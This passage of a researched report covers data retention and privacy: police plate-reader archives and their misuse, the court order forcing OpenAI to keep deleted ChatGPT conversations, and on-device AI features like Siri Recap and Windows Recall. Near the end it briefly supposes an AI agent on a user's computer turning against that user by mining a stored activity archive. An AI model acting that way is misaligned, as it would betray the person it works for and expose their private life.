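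In August 2025 Flock removed federal organisations from its statewide and national search networks, which addresses this problem more directly by limiting access. Access settings can fail too. Flock admitted to San Diego officials in June 2025 that it had mistakenly made their police department's data available to other departments in California. According to the Institute for Justice (2026), the authorities in Pflugerville, Texas, shut down the city's cameras in August 2026 after a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access. A short retention period is a useful second defence in such cases, because an outsider who gets in finds a week of records instead of a month.

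### Alerts, copies and later changes

Live alerts work without an archive of past records. In Florida, a sheriff's deputy put a young actress on a watch list in Guardian, one of Flock's competitors. He nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her car, according to a police report and his dashboard video. The alert required only her plate number and a camera that she would pass, so he could have done the same if the system had deleted every record a second after checking it.

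Deleting a record also does not remove copies that have left the system. An officer in Leechburg, Pennsylvania, sent his wife a screenshot of search results from another Flock competitor, showing her plate, to accuse her of lying. The screenshot would stay on both their phones even if the supplier erased the original record on schedule. The officer later pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression.

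EFF complains that nothing stops Flock from abandoning the new window if police customers start leaving for other suppliers. An agency can also lengthen its own window where the law allows. As with Ring's destroyed keys, the deleted records would stay lost, and after a change from seven days back to 30, the archive would take 23 days to cover a full 30 days again. But a police force that wanted to know who had driven to a protest could lengthen the window within a week of the protest and keep all the records of that day.

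Rules about who may search protect against stalking better than a shorter retention period does. Flock is requiring police to adopt two of them by the end of 2026, the case codes and an audit tool that flags abnormal searches and locks the officer out until an administrator has reviewed them. Their record so far is mixed. Marlow points out that when Flock tried to block searches made for forbidden reasons in 2025, officers found that the system accepted "hehehe" as a reason. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that less than 3% of local searches were linked to a criminal case. But Savannah's police department fired six employees in August 2026 over searches it found with the audit function. Flock presents such firings as proof that auditing works. Marlow replies that nobody can say whether the tool catches 95% or 5% of the officers who misuse the system, because the total is unknown.

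### Three minutes in New Hampshire

New Hampshire set a far shorter limit by law. The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* requires police to destroy the record of a plate beyond recovery within three minutes of capturing it. They may keep a record until the courts have finished with the case only if an alarm led officers to arrest somebody, cite them or take them into protective custody, or if it identified a vehicle named in a broadcast about a wanted or missing person.

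If a car is recorded ten times a day and each record is kept for three minutes, the records exist for a total of 30 minutes a day, so there is about a 2% chance that one exists at a random moment. This rules out nearly all reconstruction of the car's past movements. The chief in Braselton could not have looked through a week of his former girlfriend's movements, and the officer in Menasha could not have checked a visit to a clinic after the fact. The rule would not by itself stop a corrupt officer from adding a name to the watch list, which officers may update by hand during a shift.

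New Hampshire also limits what the readers can perceive. They must not be able to photograph a vehicle's occupants, and *Number Plate Scanning Device* (New Hampshire General Court, 2016) defines them to include only devices mounted on a vehicle and operated by an officer. The state's police therefore have nothing like Flock's network of unattended roadside cameras, and some of the protection comes from recording fewer plates.

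An earlier bill to allow plate readers failed partly because its opponents did not expect the limit to last. Legislator Neal Kurk wrote that police chiefs had made clear they would push within three years to extend the three-minute limit, as Government Technology reports. The law that passed in 2016 has kept the limit for ten years. It was due to expire in January 2027, but the governor signed a bill in May 2026 that cancelled the expiry, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026). Other states now look to it as a model, according to NHPR's *As states seek to rein in Flock license plate cameras* (2026). A proposal that passed committee in the Arizona Legislature would require plates to be checked against the watch list within three minutes and forbid searches of archived plates. Florida has restricted the cameras themselves,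 barring local police from placing them on state highways, as KSL's *Florida bans highway license-plate readers as backlash over surveillance spreads* reports.

### How much of the archive police need

Very few stored plates match a watch list. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) examined four agencies and found that the Los Angeles police held 320 million images, of which about 400,000 (0.1%) had produced a match when they were taken. Older figures from Maryland are similar. The ACLU's *You Are Being Tracked* (2013) reported that about one in 500 of the state's 29 million plate reads in early 2012 had produced a match, and that nearly all of those matches concerned vehicle registration or emissions tests.

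These figures show how many uninvolved drivers an archive covers, but they do not prove that it is useless. An archive is meant to help when police learn only later which car they are looking for. If somebody finds a body on Monday and a witness remembers a grey van on Thursday, the van was probably not on any list when it drove past. New Hampshire law lets police use readers to identify vehicles near a recent crime, but they can do little with such a tip because the records last only three minutes.

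A better measure would be the age of the records that solve cases, but there is very little public evidence on this. Langley writes that officers do more than 90% of searches without a full plate within a week. Marlow quotes a Flock statement that applies roughly the same figure to all searches, which is a much stronger claim. Searches without a full plate are the most likely to happen soon, because each extra day of records adds more matches for a description such as "white minivan" and the search soon stops being useful. A full plate number still identifies one car after a month. The figure also doesn't show which searches solved cases, only when officers searched. And customers who deleted their records after 30 days could not have shown any need for older ones. The California auditor found that none of the four agencies had based its retention period on how useful the images were to investigators,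 although Los Angeles kept them for at least five years.

Police and their advisers object mainly that limits slow investigations and lose leads. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, who now advises agencies and technology vendors, told the *Post* that rules which significantly limit plate readers could "chill the use of them altogether". Langley credits the system with helping to find more than 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026. Many of those finds probably came from live alerts, which a shorter retention window does not affect. It does hinder investigations that start late, such as one into a burglary that the owners discover after a fortnight's holiday. Evidence Mode cannot help in such cases, because a detective can preserve only what the system has not yet deleted.

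Flock's critics doubt that this loss justifies keeping records of everyone. The ACLU recommends a 48-hour limit, which would leave 20 sightings of the car in the earlier example. EFF wants, at minimum, a judge's warrant for any search of a particular vehicle's past movements. That is a stricter check than EU law places on many police searches of stored footage for faces. A warrant requirement would have made nearly all the stalking searches much harder, while still letting a detective with good reason look back a month. Quinn objects that police usually need plate information quickly and that waiting for a judge could delay their response to an active threat. An emergency exception could meet much of that objection, if somebody reviews each use afterwards.

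### Checking that deletion happened

Flock Safety's *Privacy and Ethics Factsheet* describes automatic "hard" deletion at the end of the old 30-day limit. Outsiders have little way to confirm this. A police administrator can search for a record that should have expired, but an empty result shows only that the search tool cannot find it, and copies may survive in backups or other internal systems. More than 1,500 agencies publish a page stating the retention period they have set, which does not confirm that records are deleted. Flock has hired the firm Bishop Fox to review the security of its products and promised to publish a summary, but its announcement did not mention testing deletion.

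New Hampshire's statute lets the attorney general's office do such a test by examining any reader and any server on which an agency stores plate data. If an agency repeatedly breaks the rules, the state's justice department can ask a court to ban it from using readers and order their confiscation. The short retention window also makes inspection simpler, since almost any unmatched plate on the device is evidence of a violation.

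Outsiders have found it much easier to check the searches than the deletion. The woman in Georgia learned how often her former boyfriend had looked her up from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public records laws. Reporters found other offenders by noticing odd patterns in such logs, and the Institute for Justice says that only a few of its cases were first discovered by internal investigations. If the logs had been deleted after seven days along with the plate records, nobody could have counted 600 searches over 13 months. AI companies that keep records of how people use their models, often for 30 days, face a similar choice. The conflict is milder for plate readers, because a log can show who searched for which plate, and when, without showing where the cameras saw the car.

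## The court order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI promises to erase a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. For about four and a half months in 2025, a federal court in New York required the company to keep deleted conversations because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The court later made OpenAI give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million other conversations, with names and other identifying details removed.

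The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. They accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models, and of running a chatbot that reproduces the articles for people who have not paid. The best evidence on the second accusation is the text ChatGPT produced, which is in OpenAI's logs.

### The order of May 2025

ChatGPT saves conversations unless the user deletes them or opens a Temporary Chat, which disappears when closed. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep every conversation. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages disputes over evidence in the case, refused. But she asked why OpenAI could not set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. She imagined a reader who had used ChatGPT to get around the *Times*'s paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete all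 his searches.

When the publishers renewed their request in May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would set the deleted chats aside. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

Lightcap (2025) told OpenAI's customers in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It also covered most businesses that build products on OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, or API customers with a zero data retention agreement. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang said that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI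 Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that it already held tens of billions of conversations, far more than anyone could analyse except by sampling, and that nobody had produced evidence of users deleting chats to hide what they had done. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports.

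The two sides then agreed to narrow the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to save new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains listed by the publishers, many of them obscure news sites.

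OpenAI said in October 2025 that the remaining archive covered April to September and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. The archive presumably starts in April because chats deleted in the middle of that month were still in the 30-day window before permanent deletion when the court issued the order.

### Deleting a record and never making one

OpenAI's policy had always made an exception to its promise to delete for data the company has to keep for legal or security reasons. When someone deleted a chat in June 2025, it disappeared from their account as usual, but OpenAI kept a copy, and nothing on the screen showed this.

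Deletion did protect people whose 30 days had run out before 13 May, since the order could not bring those chats back. But a promise to delete data later holds only if nobody with authority changes it first. Governments can change it as well as courts. In 2006 the European Union required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years, until the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule in 2014. A company can also change its own policy, as Flock's customers can change their retention windows.

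OpenAI never logs prompts or responses for customers with zero data retention, so it had nothing of theirs to preserve, but it also can't search their conversations later for misuse. Enterprise customers were exempt only because the judge excluded them from the order. OpenAI stores their chats for as long as their administrators choose, so another judge could order it to preserve them.

A court may be able to order even a provider that retains no data to start saving it. In 2007 a magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start saving data about its visitors that its servers had held only briefly in working memory. A similar order against an AI provider would be much more intrusive than a freeze on deletion, and it could cover only future conversations.

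### The 20 million conversations

The second dispute concerned chats that users had not deleted. The publishers wanted a sample of 120 million but eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. It therefore mostly exposed people who had kept ChatGPT's default setting.

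OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, offering instead to search for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required all 20 million. She found that OpenAI had not explained why two safeguards were inadequate: its own removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the lawyers could do with the material. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims. The publishers, who call themselves News Plaintiffs in court, called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

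Stein sided with Wang on 5 January 2026, holding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had cited a wiretap case, but Stein thought its users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls the government had intercepted, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. On that reasoning, OpenAI's routine retention of conversations helped weaken their legal protection.

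OpenAI complied. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, from before OpenAI had a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had assembled 78 million of these by June 2023 for its own tests and stripped them of identifying details, according to News Plaintiffs (2026). If OpenAI has really cut the link between these copies of the logs and their authors' accounts, it may be unable to find an author's copies when asked to delete them.

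By early November 2026, the case was awaiting a ruling on whether the judge could decide it without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Whether removing names is enough

OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, using an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand per log and called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version five weeks later, but the publishers complain that it still hides many of their own names and web addresses, which makes it hard to search for their articles. Some of this may be unavoidable, because a tool that hides personal names and links will tend to hide bylines and links to news stories too.

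Leaving more of the text readable also leaves more clues to its author. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one of the users, Thelma Arnold of Lilburn, Georgia, from her searches. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an article attacking Wang's decision, calls "anonymized data" a "gibberish term" because people can be identified in ways like this. That is too sweeping, because identifying somebody from scattered clues takes effort, and nobody would have bothered to do it for most people.

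Language models greatly reduce the effort of identifying people from their writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent full internet access and asked it to identify people from pseudonymous text alone. Some were users of Hacker News, a technology forum. Others had been interviewed by Anthropic's AI interviewer, and those transcripts are closer to a ChatGPT log than forum posts are. The agent identified people in both groups with high precision, which would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

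The researchers also built a method for matching people across two large collections of text. A language model first extracts clues to each person's identity, such as an occupation or an unusual interest, from what they have written. The system turns these clues into vectors and searches the other collection for the nearest ones. A model then compares the best candidates in detail and rejects those that do not fit. In one test, the system had to match users across different Reddit communities about films. In another, it had to match the earlier part of each user's Reddit history to the later part. Well-known earlier attacks, such as the one on film ratings that Netflix had released, needed structured data, whereas this method works on ordinary prose.

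Precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct. The match rate, or recall, is the share of all the writers that the system correctly identifies. An attacker can usually raise precision by proposing only the most confident matches, but then misses more people. Even a low match rate is a serious problem when the archive is large. Suppose an attacker could propose an author for only one in every 1,000 of the 20 million conversations, and was right nine times out of ten. The attacker would identify who wrote 18,000 conversations and attribute another 2,000 to the wrong people, who might have trouble proving they did not write them.

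The real figure for the ChatGPT sample could be much lower, because the sample consists of separate conversations, whereas a Reddit history contains many posts by one person. If OpenAI drew the sample at random from 20 billion conversations, it took one in 1,000, and somebody with 500 conversations probably has none in it. Many ChatGPT users have also published nothing under their own name for a system to match. But some single conversations reveal a lot about the user, such as a request to improve a CV or draft a letter to a particular landlord.

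The risk of re-identification grows over time, because the text stays the same while the tools improve. Each step of Lermen and colleagues' method relies on a language model, so anyone who still has the text can run it again with a better one. People also keep publishing new material to match against. OpenAI removed details from the sample in 2025 and cannot remove more from copies that others hold. Removing names is worthwhile, since it stops a lawyer or a clerk from accidentally learning a neighbour's secrets, but it is a poor substitute for not having the text. For now, the people whose chats are in the sample depend more on the protective order and on access controls that OpenAI designed to stop the *Times* copying irrelevant chats. These protections work only while people obey them and nobody steals the data.

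### The case for preserving evidence

Courts can override a deletion policy because a company could otherwise destroy evidence of its own wrongdoing during a lawsuit and claim to be protecting privacy. American litigants must therefore preserve relevant evidence once they know of a lawsuit or should expect one. If a company deliberately deprives its opponent of electronic records, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

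In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting billions of ChatGPT conversations and nearly all its API logs after the lawsuit began, and asked the court to punish it. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after Wang's order and, as a result, had to replace more than a million of those chosen for the sample. Wang remarked in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had obeyed. OpenAI has denied deleting anything in response to the litigation and accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also points out that it told the *Times* about its deletion practices in February 2024 and heard no objection for ten months. If OpenAI did keep deleting conversations after the order, some users got the deletion they had asked for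 only because the company broke that order, which neither they nor the publishers could have seen from outside.

Wang's worry about the paywall reader was reasonable, because deletions can bias a sample. According to OpenAI, the publishers implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept was irrelevant, which leaves at most six relevant chats in every 100,000. Suppose the rate among retained chats was six in 100,000, users had deleted a tenth of all chats, and the deleted chats were five times as likely to contain an article. The rate across all chats would then be 8.4 in 100,000, so a sample of retained chats would understate it by nearly 30%.

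But a random sample of deleted chats would be enough to find such a difference. A million of them would contain about 300 relevant ones, compared with about 60 in a million retained chats. Wang's *Order* of 16 May 2025 had invited proposals for such a comparison, and on 27 May she endorsed one from OpenAI, but she kept the full order in force during the work. Preserving a random sample of deleted chats from the start would have tested her suspicion while letting OpenAI erase nearly all the others. The argument for keeping everything was even weaker for the API, because its customers cannot select particular logs for early deletion and so could not have used deletion to hide anything.

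## Recording everything on the device with Siri Recap and Windows Recall

A court could order OpenAI to preserve its users' conversations because OpenAI had them. On-device processing is meant to avoid that problem by never sending the raw data to the company. Apple and Microsoft have relied on this approach to justify products that perceive much more than earlier ones did. The newest Apple Watches can listen to conversations all day, and Windows Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds.

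### What the watch hears and keeps

Apple announced two listening features, Live Rewind and Siri Recap, in September 2026 for the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. The features reached beta testers on 3 November, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026). Both are off until the wearer turns them on.

Live Rewind shows an Apple Watch wearer what somebody has just said. The watch holds recent sound in a buffer, where new sound replaces the old, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work*. If the wearer presses the crown twice, the watch and phone transcribe the last 15 seconds word for word. Apple says the text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

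Siri Recap needs no button press. When a small model on the watch detects speech nearby, the sound goes into the Secure Exclave, a compartment of the chip that none of the operating system, the apps, the wearer or Apple can read. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to a matching compartment in the paired iPhone, which transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. Both devices then delete the sound. The phone sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests, where a model writes the summary. Fortuna (2026) notes in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* that the phone also sends some context, such as calendar entries and rough place labels like "home".

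Apple says the servers keep nothing. The summary goes back to the Siri app, which deletes it after one, three or seven days unless the wearer saves it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026).

Siri Recap is therefore only partly on-device. A ten-minute conversation at a typical 150 words a minute is 1,500 words long, so several hundred words of it may leave the phone. Those words could include a diagnosis or a friend's plans to leave her husband. Apple designed the summaries to omit some sensitive details, such as financial data and government identity numbers, but warns that the filter may miss some of them.

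Apple also says that the features "don't create audio recordings". Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, called a similar line in the Watch app disingenuous, because other Apple documents describe the devices recording sound and then deleting it. He has a point, but deleting the sound is still useful, because nobody can then play back a tone of voice, and a thief or a court can obtain only the text.

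### Conversations the wearer took no part in

*With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes how Cox wore a Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend with Siri Recap set to listen all day. The watch summarised a therapy session that his partner was having, as well as some of what it overheard when his partner was on the phone in a different room. In a café on the Monday, it summarised his chat with a barista, who didn't know it was listening. It then summarised the barista's conversations with other customers while Cox sat typing in a corner. The summary included the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived, a detail Cox had not consciously heard.

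Apple's documentation says that Siri Recap will "prioritize conversations that you're participating in over conversations between people passing by". Cox writes that "That isn't the reality." However, Apple is promising less than it seems to, because priority matters only when conversations compete, and Cox was silent while the barista talked. Apple says the system relies on signals such as how long the speech lasts and how intelligible it is. A long, clear conversation at the next table and a therapy session in a quiet flat would both score highly on these signals.

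When Cox asked about the results, Apple repeated its published explanation that the feature favours whatever is most audible to the wearer, and that in a quiet lecture room it summarises the lecturer. Summarising lectures is useful, but it requires the watch to take notes on people the wearer is not talking to. Apple could instead discard any conversation in which the watch did not detect the wearer's own voice. That would have excluded the therapy session, but it would also exclude lectures.

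Cox's article describes one reporter's test of beta software, and he deliberately chose the setting that captures the most. But Apple offers that setting, and he did not have to bypass any safeguard to use it. In IT Brief's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), the reporter captured some private conversations by accident because the feature stays on until somebody turns it off. Apple lets wearers restrict it by time and place, which would help those who remember to set the restrictions.

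People nearby get little or no warning. Live Rewind plays a chime when the wearer uses it, though Cox found that people in mid-conversation sometimes couldn't hear it. Siri Recap gives them no signal. According to IT Brief, the watch shows no visual indicator because it isn't technically recording. Meta executives have discussed leaving the recording light off on glasses that would likewise keep no raw recordings. In both cases, the retention limit becomes a reason not to warn bystanders, even though something they said or did may still end up in a stranger's notes.

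Even a low rate of use could make private conversation in public places uncertain. If a fraction *s* of people have such a feature switched on, and each of the *n* other people in a room is equally likely to be one of them, the chance that at least one is listening is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If 5% of people used Siri Recap, the chance that at least one of 20 other people in a café was using it would be about 64%. Many of those watches would be too far away to pick up a speaker's words clearly, but the speaker could not tell which ones.

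The law may also apply to devices that listen without keeping a recording. Some American states, including California, require everyone in a private conversation to consent to being recorded. *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, points out that such laws usually cover eavesdropping too, so deleting the sound may not be enough to comply. Apple's documentation asks wearers to "consider those around you". The features are not available in the European Union or China, or to anyone under 18.

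### Windows Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a "photographic memory" for its new Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models. Recall saves screenshots, and a model on the computer analyses them so the user can later search for something by describing it. A computer that saved one screenshot every five seconds would take 5,760 in an eight-hour day, and would hold about half a million if it kept each one for 90 days.

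Microsoft said from the start that the pictures would stay on the computer. Security researchers who examined early versions found that Recall stored the text it had read from the screen in an unencrypted database. Disk encryption protected the text when the computer was switched off, but once the owner signed in, any program running under their account could copy it. Alexander Hagenah, a Swiss security specialist, released a tool called TotalRecall to demonstrate this.

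Malicious software could already spy on a screen, but Recall would also have let it see earlier activity. A program that watches for one day normally sees one day of activity, but if it can also copy an archive of the previous 90 days, it gets 91. A long retention window gives the same advantage to a police officer who searches license plate records.

Microsoft changed its plans for Recall within weeks. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), it announced that the feature would be off by default and would require users to sign in again before viewing anything. Microsoft then withdrew Recall from the launch of the new computers. A redesigned version reached testers in November 2024 and Copilot+ PCs generally in April 2025, according to a timeline by Voss.

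Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design. Recall encrypts each picture, and a security chip protects the keys. When the user asks for pictures, Recall decrypts them in a trusted execution environment isolated even from the PC's administrators. The user must set up face or fingerprint recognition, and access times out. Users can exclude particular apps and websites, choose how long to keep the pictures, or remove Recall entirely.

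Recall also has a filter, on by default, for passwords, identity numbers and payment cards. In December 2024 Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware found that it worked on the payment pages of two online shops but failed when he typed a card number into Notepad and when he filled in a loan application containing a Social Security number. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* also reports that Recall had captured such numbers.

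A filter like this has to recognise sensitive information from its appearance and surroundings, and a number in a plain text file offers few clues. Microsoft says only that the filter "helps reduce" what Recall stores. If secrets appear on somebody's screen 1,000 times a year and the filter catches 99% of those appearances, Recall still saves ten. The filter also isn't designed to remove other kinds of sensitive information, such as a friend's message about an illness.

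Some app developers therefore block the pictures themselves. In 2025 the messaging app Signal began marking its window on Windows 11 as copy-protected, which makes Recall skip it. This protects the sender of a message, who can't control the recipient's Recall settings. According to Bot Mutiny, Signal has since restricted screenshots on iPhones running iOS 27, and on Android phones when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen.

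### What the 2026 test found

Hagenah tested the redesigned Recall and reported a new weakness to Microsoft in March 2026. He praised the protected environment, which he did not break. But Recall has to pass decrypted pictures to an ordinary part of Windows to display them, and a malicious program running under the same user's account can access them there. Windows Central quotes his explanation that the tool he built can prompt the user to sign in, or wait until they do, and then use that session. It could also obtain the most recent pictures without any sign-in.

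On 3 April, Microsoft classified the finding as "not a vulnerability". iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* notes that an attack requires local access as the logged-in user. Microsoft's position is common in computer security. Windows generally lets programs act for the person who starts them, so malicious software with that much access can already read documents and capture the screen. PC Gamer suggests a full fix could require rebuilding the foundations of the operating system.

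But that defence suits an ordinary file better than Recall, which may contain a copy of nearly everything the user has looked at for months, including private messages the user never saved to disk. Microsoft said in its 2024 post that the sign-in timeout restricts malware trying to "ride along" with the user, which is close to what Hagenah demonstrated. The redesign made Recall much safer than the first version, because a program can no longer simply copy an unencrypted database once the owner has signed in, but a large archive is still not safe on a computer that is already infected.

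Recall's future is uncertain. In January 2026, Windows Central reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea. In October, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) described a memory app that Microsoft was testing, which stores only what the user deliberately saves. This limits what the system perceives much more tightly than Recall does. However, the test version can process the saved material with cloud models, so more of that data may leave the device. Microsoft has not announced a release or confirmed that the app would replace Recall.

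### Who local processing keeps out

Local processing protects best against the provider and against mass collection. If Microsoft never receives the screenshots, its employees cannot browse them the way a Ring employee browsed customers' videos, and a thief who breaks into its servers cannot steal them. Police cannot ask Microsoft for every computer whose screen showed a particular name. They have to obtain the computers one at a time, which is slow enough to prevent most speculative searches. Siri Recap gives weaker protection because the condensed text passes through Apple's servers, but Apple says it has no key to the saved summaries if the wearer uses two-factor authentication and a device passcode.

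The protection largely disappears for anyone who can unlock the device, as partners often can. Once the user has set up Recall, it accepts a PIN as a fallback, so somebody who knows the PIN may be able to look through months of messages and searches in an evening. Many of the officers accused of misusing plate readers had allegedly spied on partners or former partners, and a partner at home could do so without a police login. With Siri Recap, the device's owner could also spy on other people. For example, a controlling husband could leave his watch listening in a room and later read what his wife told her sister.

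Thieves are a smaller problem if the device is locked, because both products encrypt what they store. But a thief who has watched the owner enter the PIN has much the same access as the partner.

Microsoft has partly addressed the risk that employers will use Recall to monitor staff. A company's administrators can turn off the saving of snapshots on work computers, but Microsoft says they cannot turn it on for an employee. An employer can still install other monitoring software or ask a worker to open their archive during an investigation. Apple's features raise a different problem at work, because a manager may not know which staff in a meeting are taking automatic notes.

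Officials can seize a device, and American courts disagree about when officials may force the owner to unlock it. Apple says that "no recording exists" to hand over. That is true of the sound once the devices delete it, but the summaries remain for up to a week, or for as long as the wearer saves them. If the wearer is involved in a lawsuit, the duty to preserve evidence might also require turning off automatic deletion, just as it overrode OpenAI's promise to its users.

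Such evidence could be misleading. Cox's partner said that the summary of the therapy session was inaccurate. IT Brief's reporter found that Siri got a health-related detail wrong in her conversation with her husband, attributed an acquaintance's job producing a musical to her, and presented television dialogue in the same way as real conversations. Because the devices have deleted the sound, nobody can check a disputed summary against it. The lack of speaker labels protects people from having a remark attributed to them, but also makes it harder to prove that somebody else said it.

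Keeping data on the device does not by itself limit what an AI system on the same device can learn. The Pantheon test version can give outside AI tools, such as Anthropic's Claude, access to a user's saved material. An agent that runs under the user's account could in principle exploit a Recall archive much as malicious software could. If such an agent ever worked against its user, a searchable history of the user's messages, finances and habits would help it, regardless of where the models that produced the history had run. How much the device keeps and which programs can read it matter far more for this threat.

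### The cost in usefulness

A phone has far less memory than a data centre. To run at a reasonable speed, a model needs its parameters, the numbers that it learned in training, in the device's working memory. They take up

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

bytes. The model that Apple described for its devices in 2025 had about three billion parameters, squeezed to two bits each, which comes to 0.75 gigabytes. A cloud model with a trillion parameters at four bits each needs 500 gigabytes, more than 60 times the entire working memory of an iPhone 16.

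Larger models usually store more knowledge and reason better. In 2025, Apple published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Its on-device model scored about 68%, its server model 80% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%. Models of every size have improved since then, and an exam of short questions probably understates the gap on long tasks, where small errors accumulate. A powerful home computer can run better models than a phone can. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the benchmark performance of the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

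The gap matters much less for narrow tasks. Live Rewind only has to transcribe speech, which the watch and phone can do alone. For Siri Recap, the phone does the transcribing and condensing, but a cloud model writes the summary.

Local processing also excludes people with older equipment. Siri Recap requires one of two new watches and an iPhone 16 or later. Recall requires a chip that can perform 40 trillion operations a second. GeekWire (2026) reported in April that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. The Pantheon test version has no such requirement, because it can use cloud models.

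Reviewers have complained more about vague summaries than about a lack of intelligence. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concludes after two weeks of testing that the privacy safeguards limit the feature's usefulness. When IT Brief's reporter tried it, one summary of a family conversation included the point "Reassurance given that there will be enough food". A better model on the phone might reduce errors, but it would not fix the vagueness, because Apple deliberately leaves out detail. The reporter did find some summaries helpful, including one that reminded her of a detail she wanted for a story. She also found the watch less intrusive than gadgets that keep full transcripts.

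### How an update can move the processing

Amazon used to let owners of a few Echo speakers and displays in the United States stop Alexa, its voice assistant, from sending their recordings to the cloud. The device turned speech into text itself and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025, although the devices could still transcribe speech. It said that Alexa's new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud.

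Amazon switched those owners to a setting that sends their recordings to Amazon, which deletes them after processing. The owners now rely on Amazon's promise to delete the audio rather than on a limit on where it goes. Amazon had a poor record on such promises. In 2023 it agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them.

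Apple or Microsoft could make a similar change. The Secure Exclave is a hardware barrier, but Apple writes the software that controls what leaves it, and an update could send the full transcript to the cloud instead of a condensed one. As cloud models improve, the commercial pressure to send them more data will probably grow.

The consequences would depend on how much the device had kept. Apple could not recover sound that its watches had already deleted, so a change would affect only later conversations. Recall keeps its pictures, so an update that uploaded them could expose months of past activity at once. Microsoft says any future option to share data would require the user's informed and explicit action, but the company could revise that policy.

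Outsiders can check some of this more easily than they can check a cloud service. They can disconnect a computer from the internet to see whether Recall still works, then monitor what the computer sends when it reconnects. Encryption may hide the contents, but a sudden upload of thousands of pictures would be hard to disguise. Hagenah could test both versions of Recall because they ran on computers he controlled. Testing the part of Siri Recap that runs on Apple's servers would require Apple's help.

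## Private cloud processing that outsiders can check

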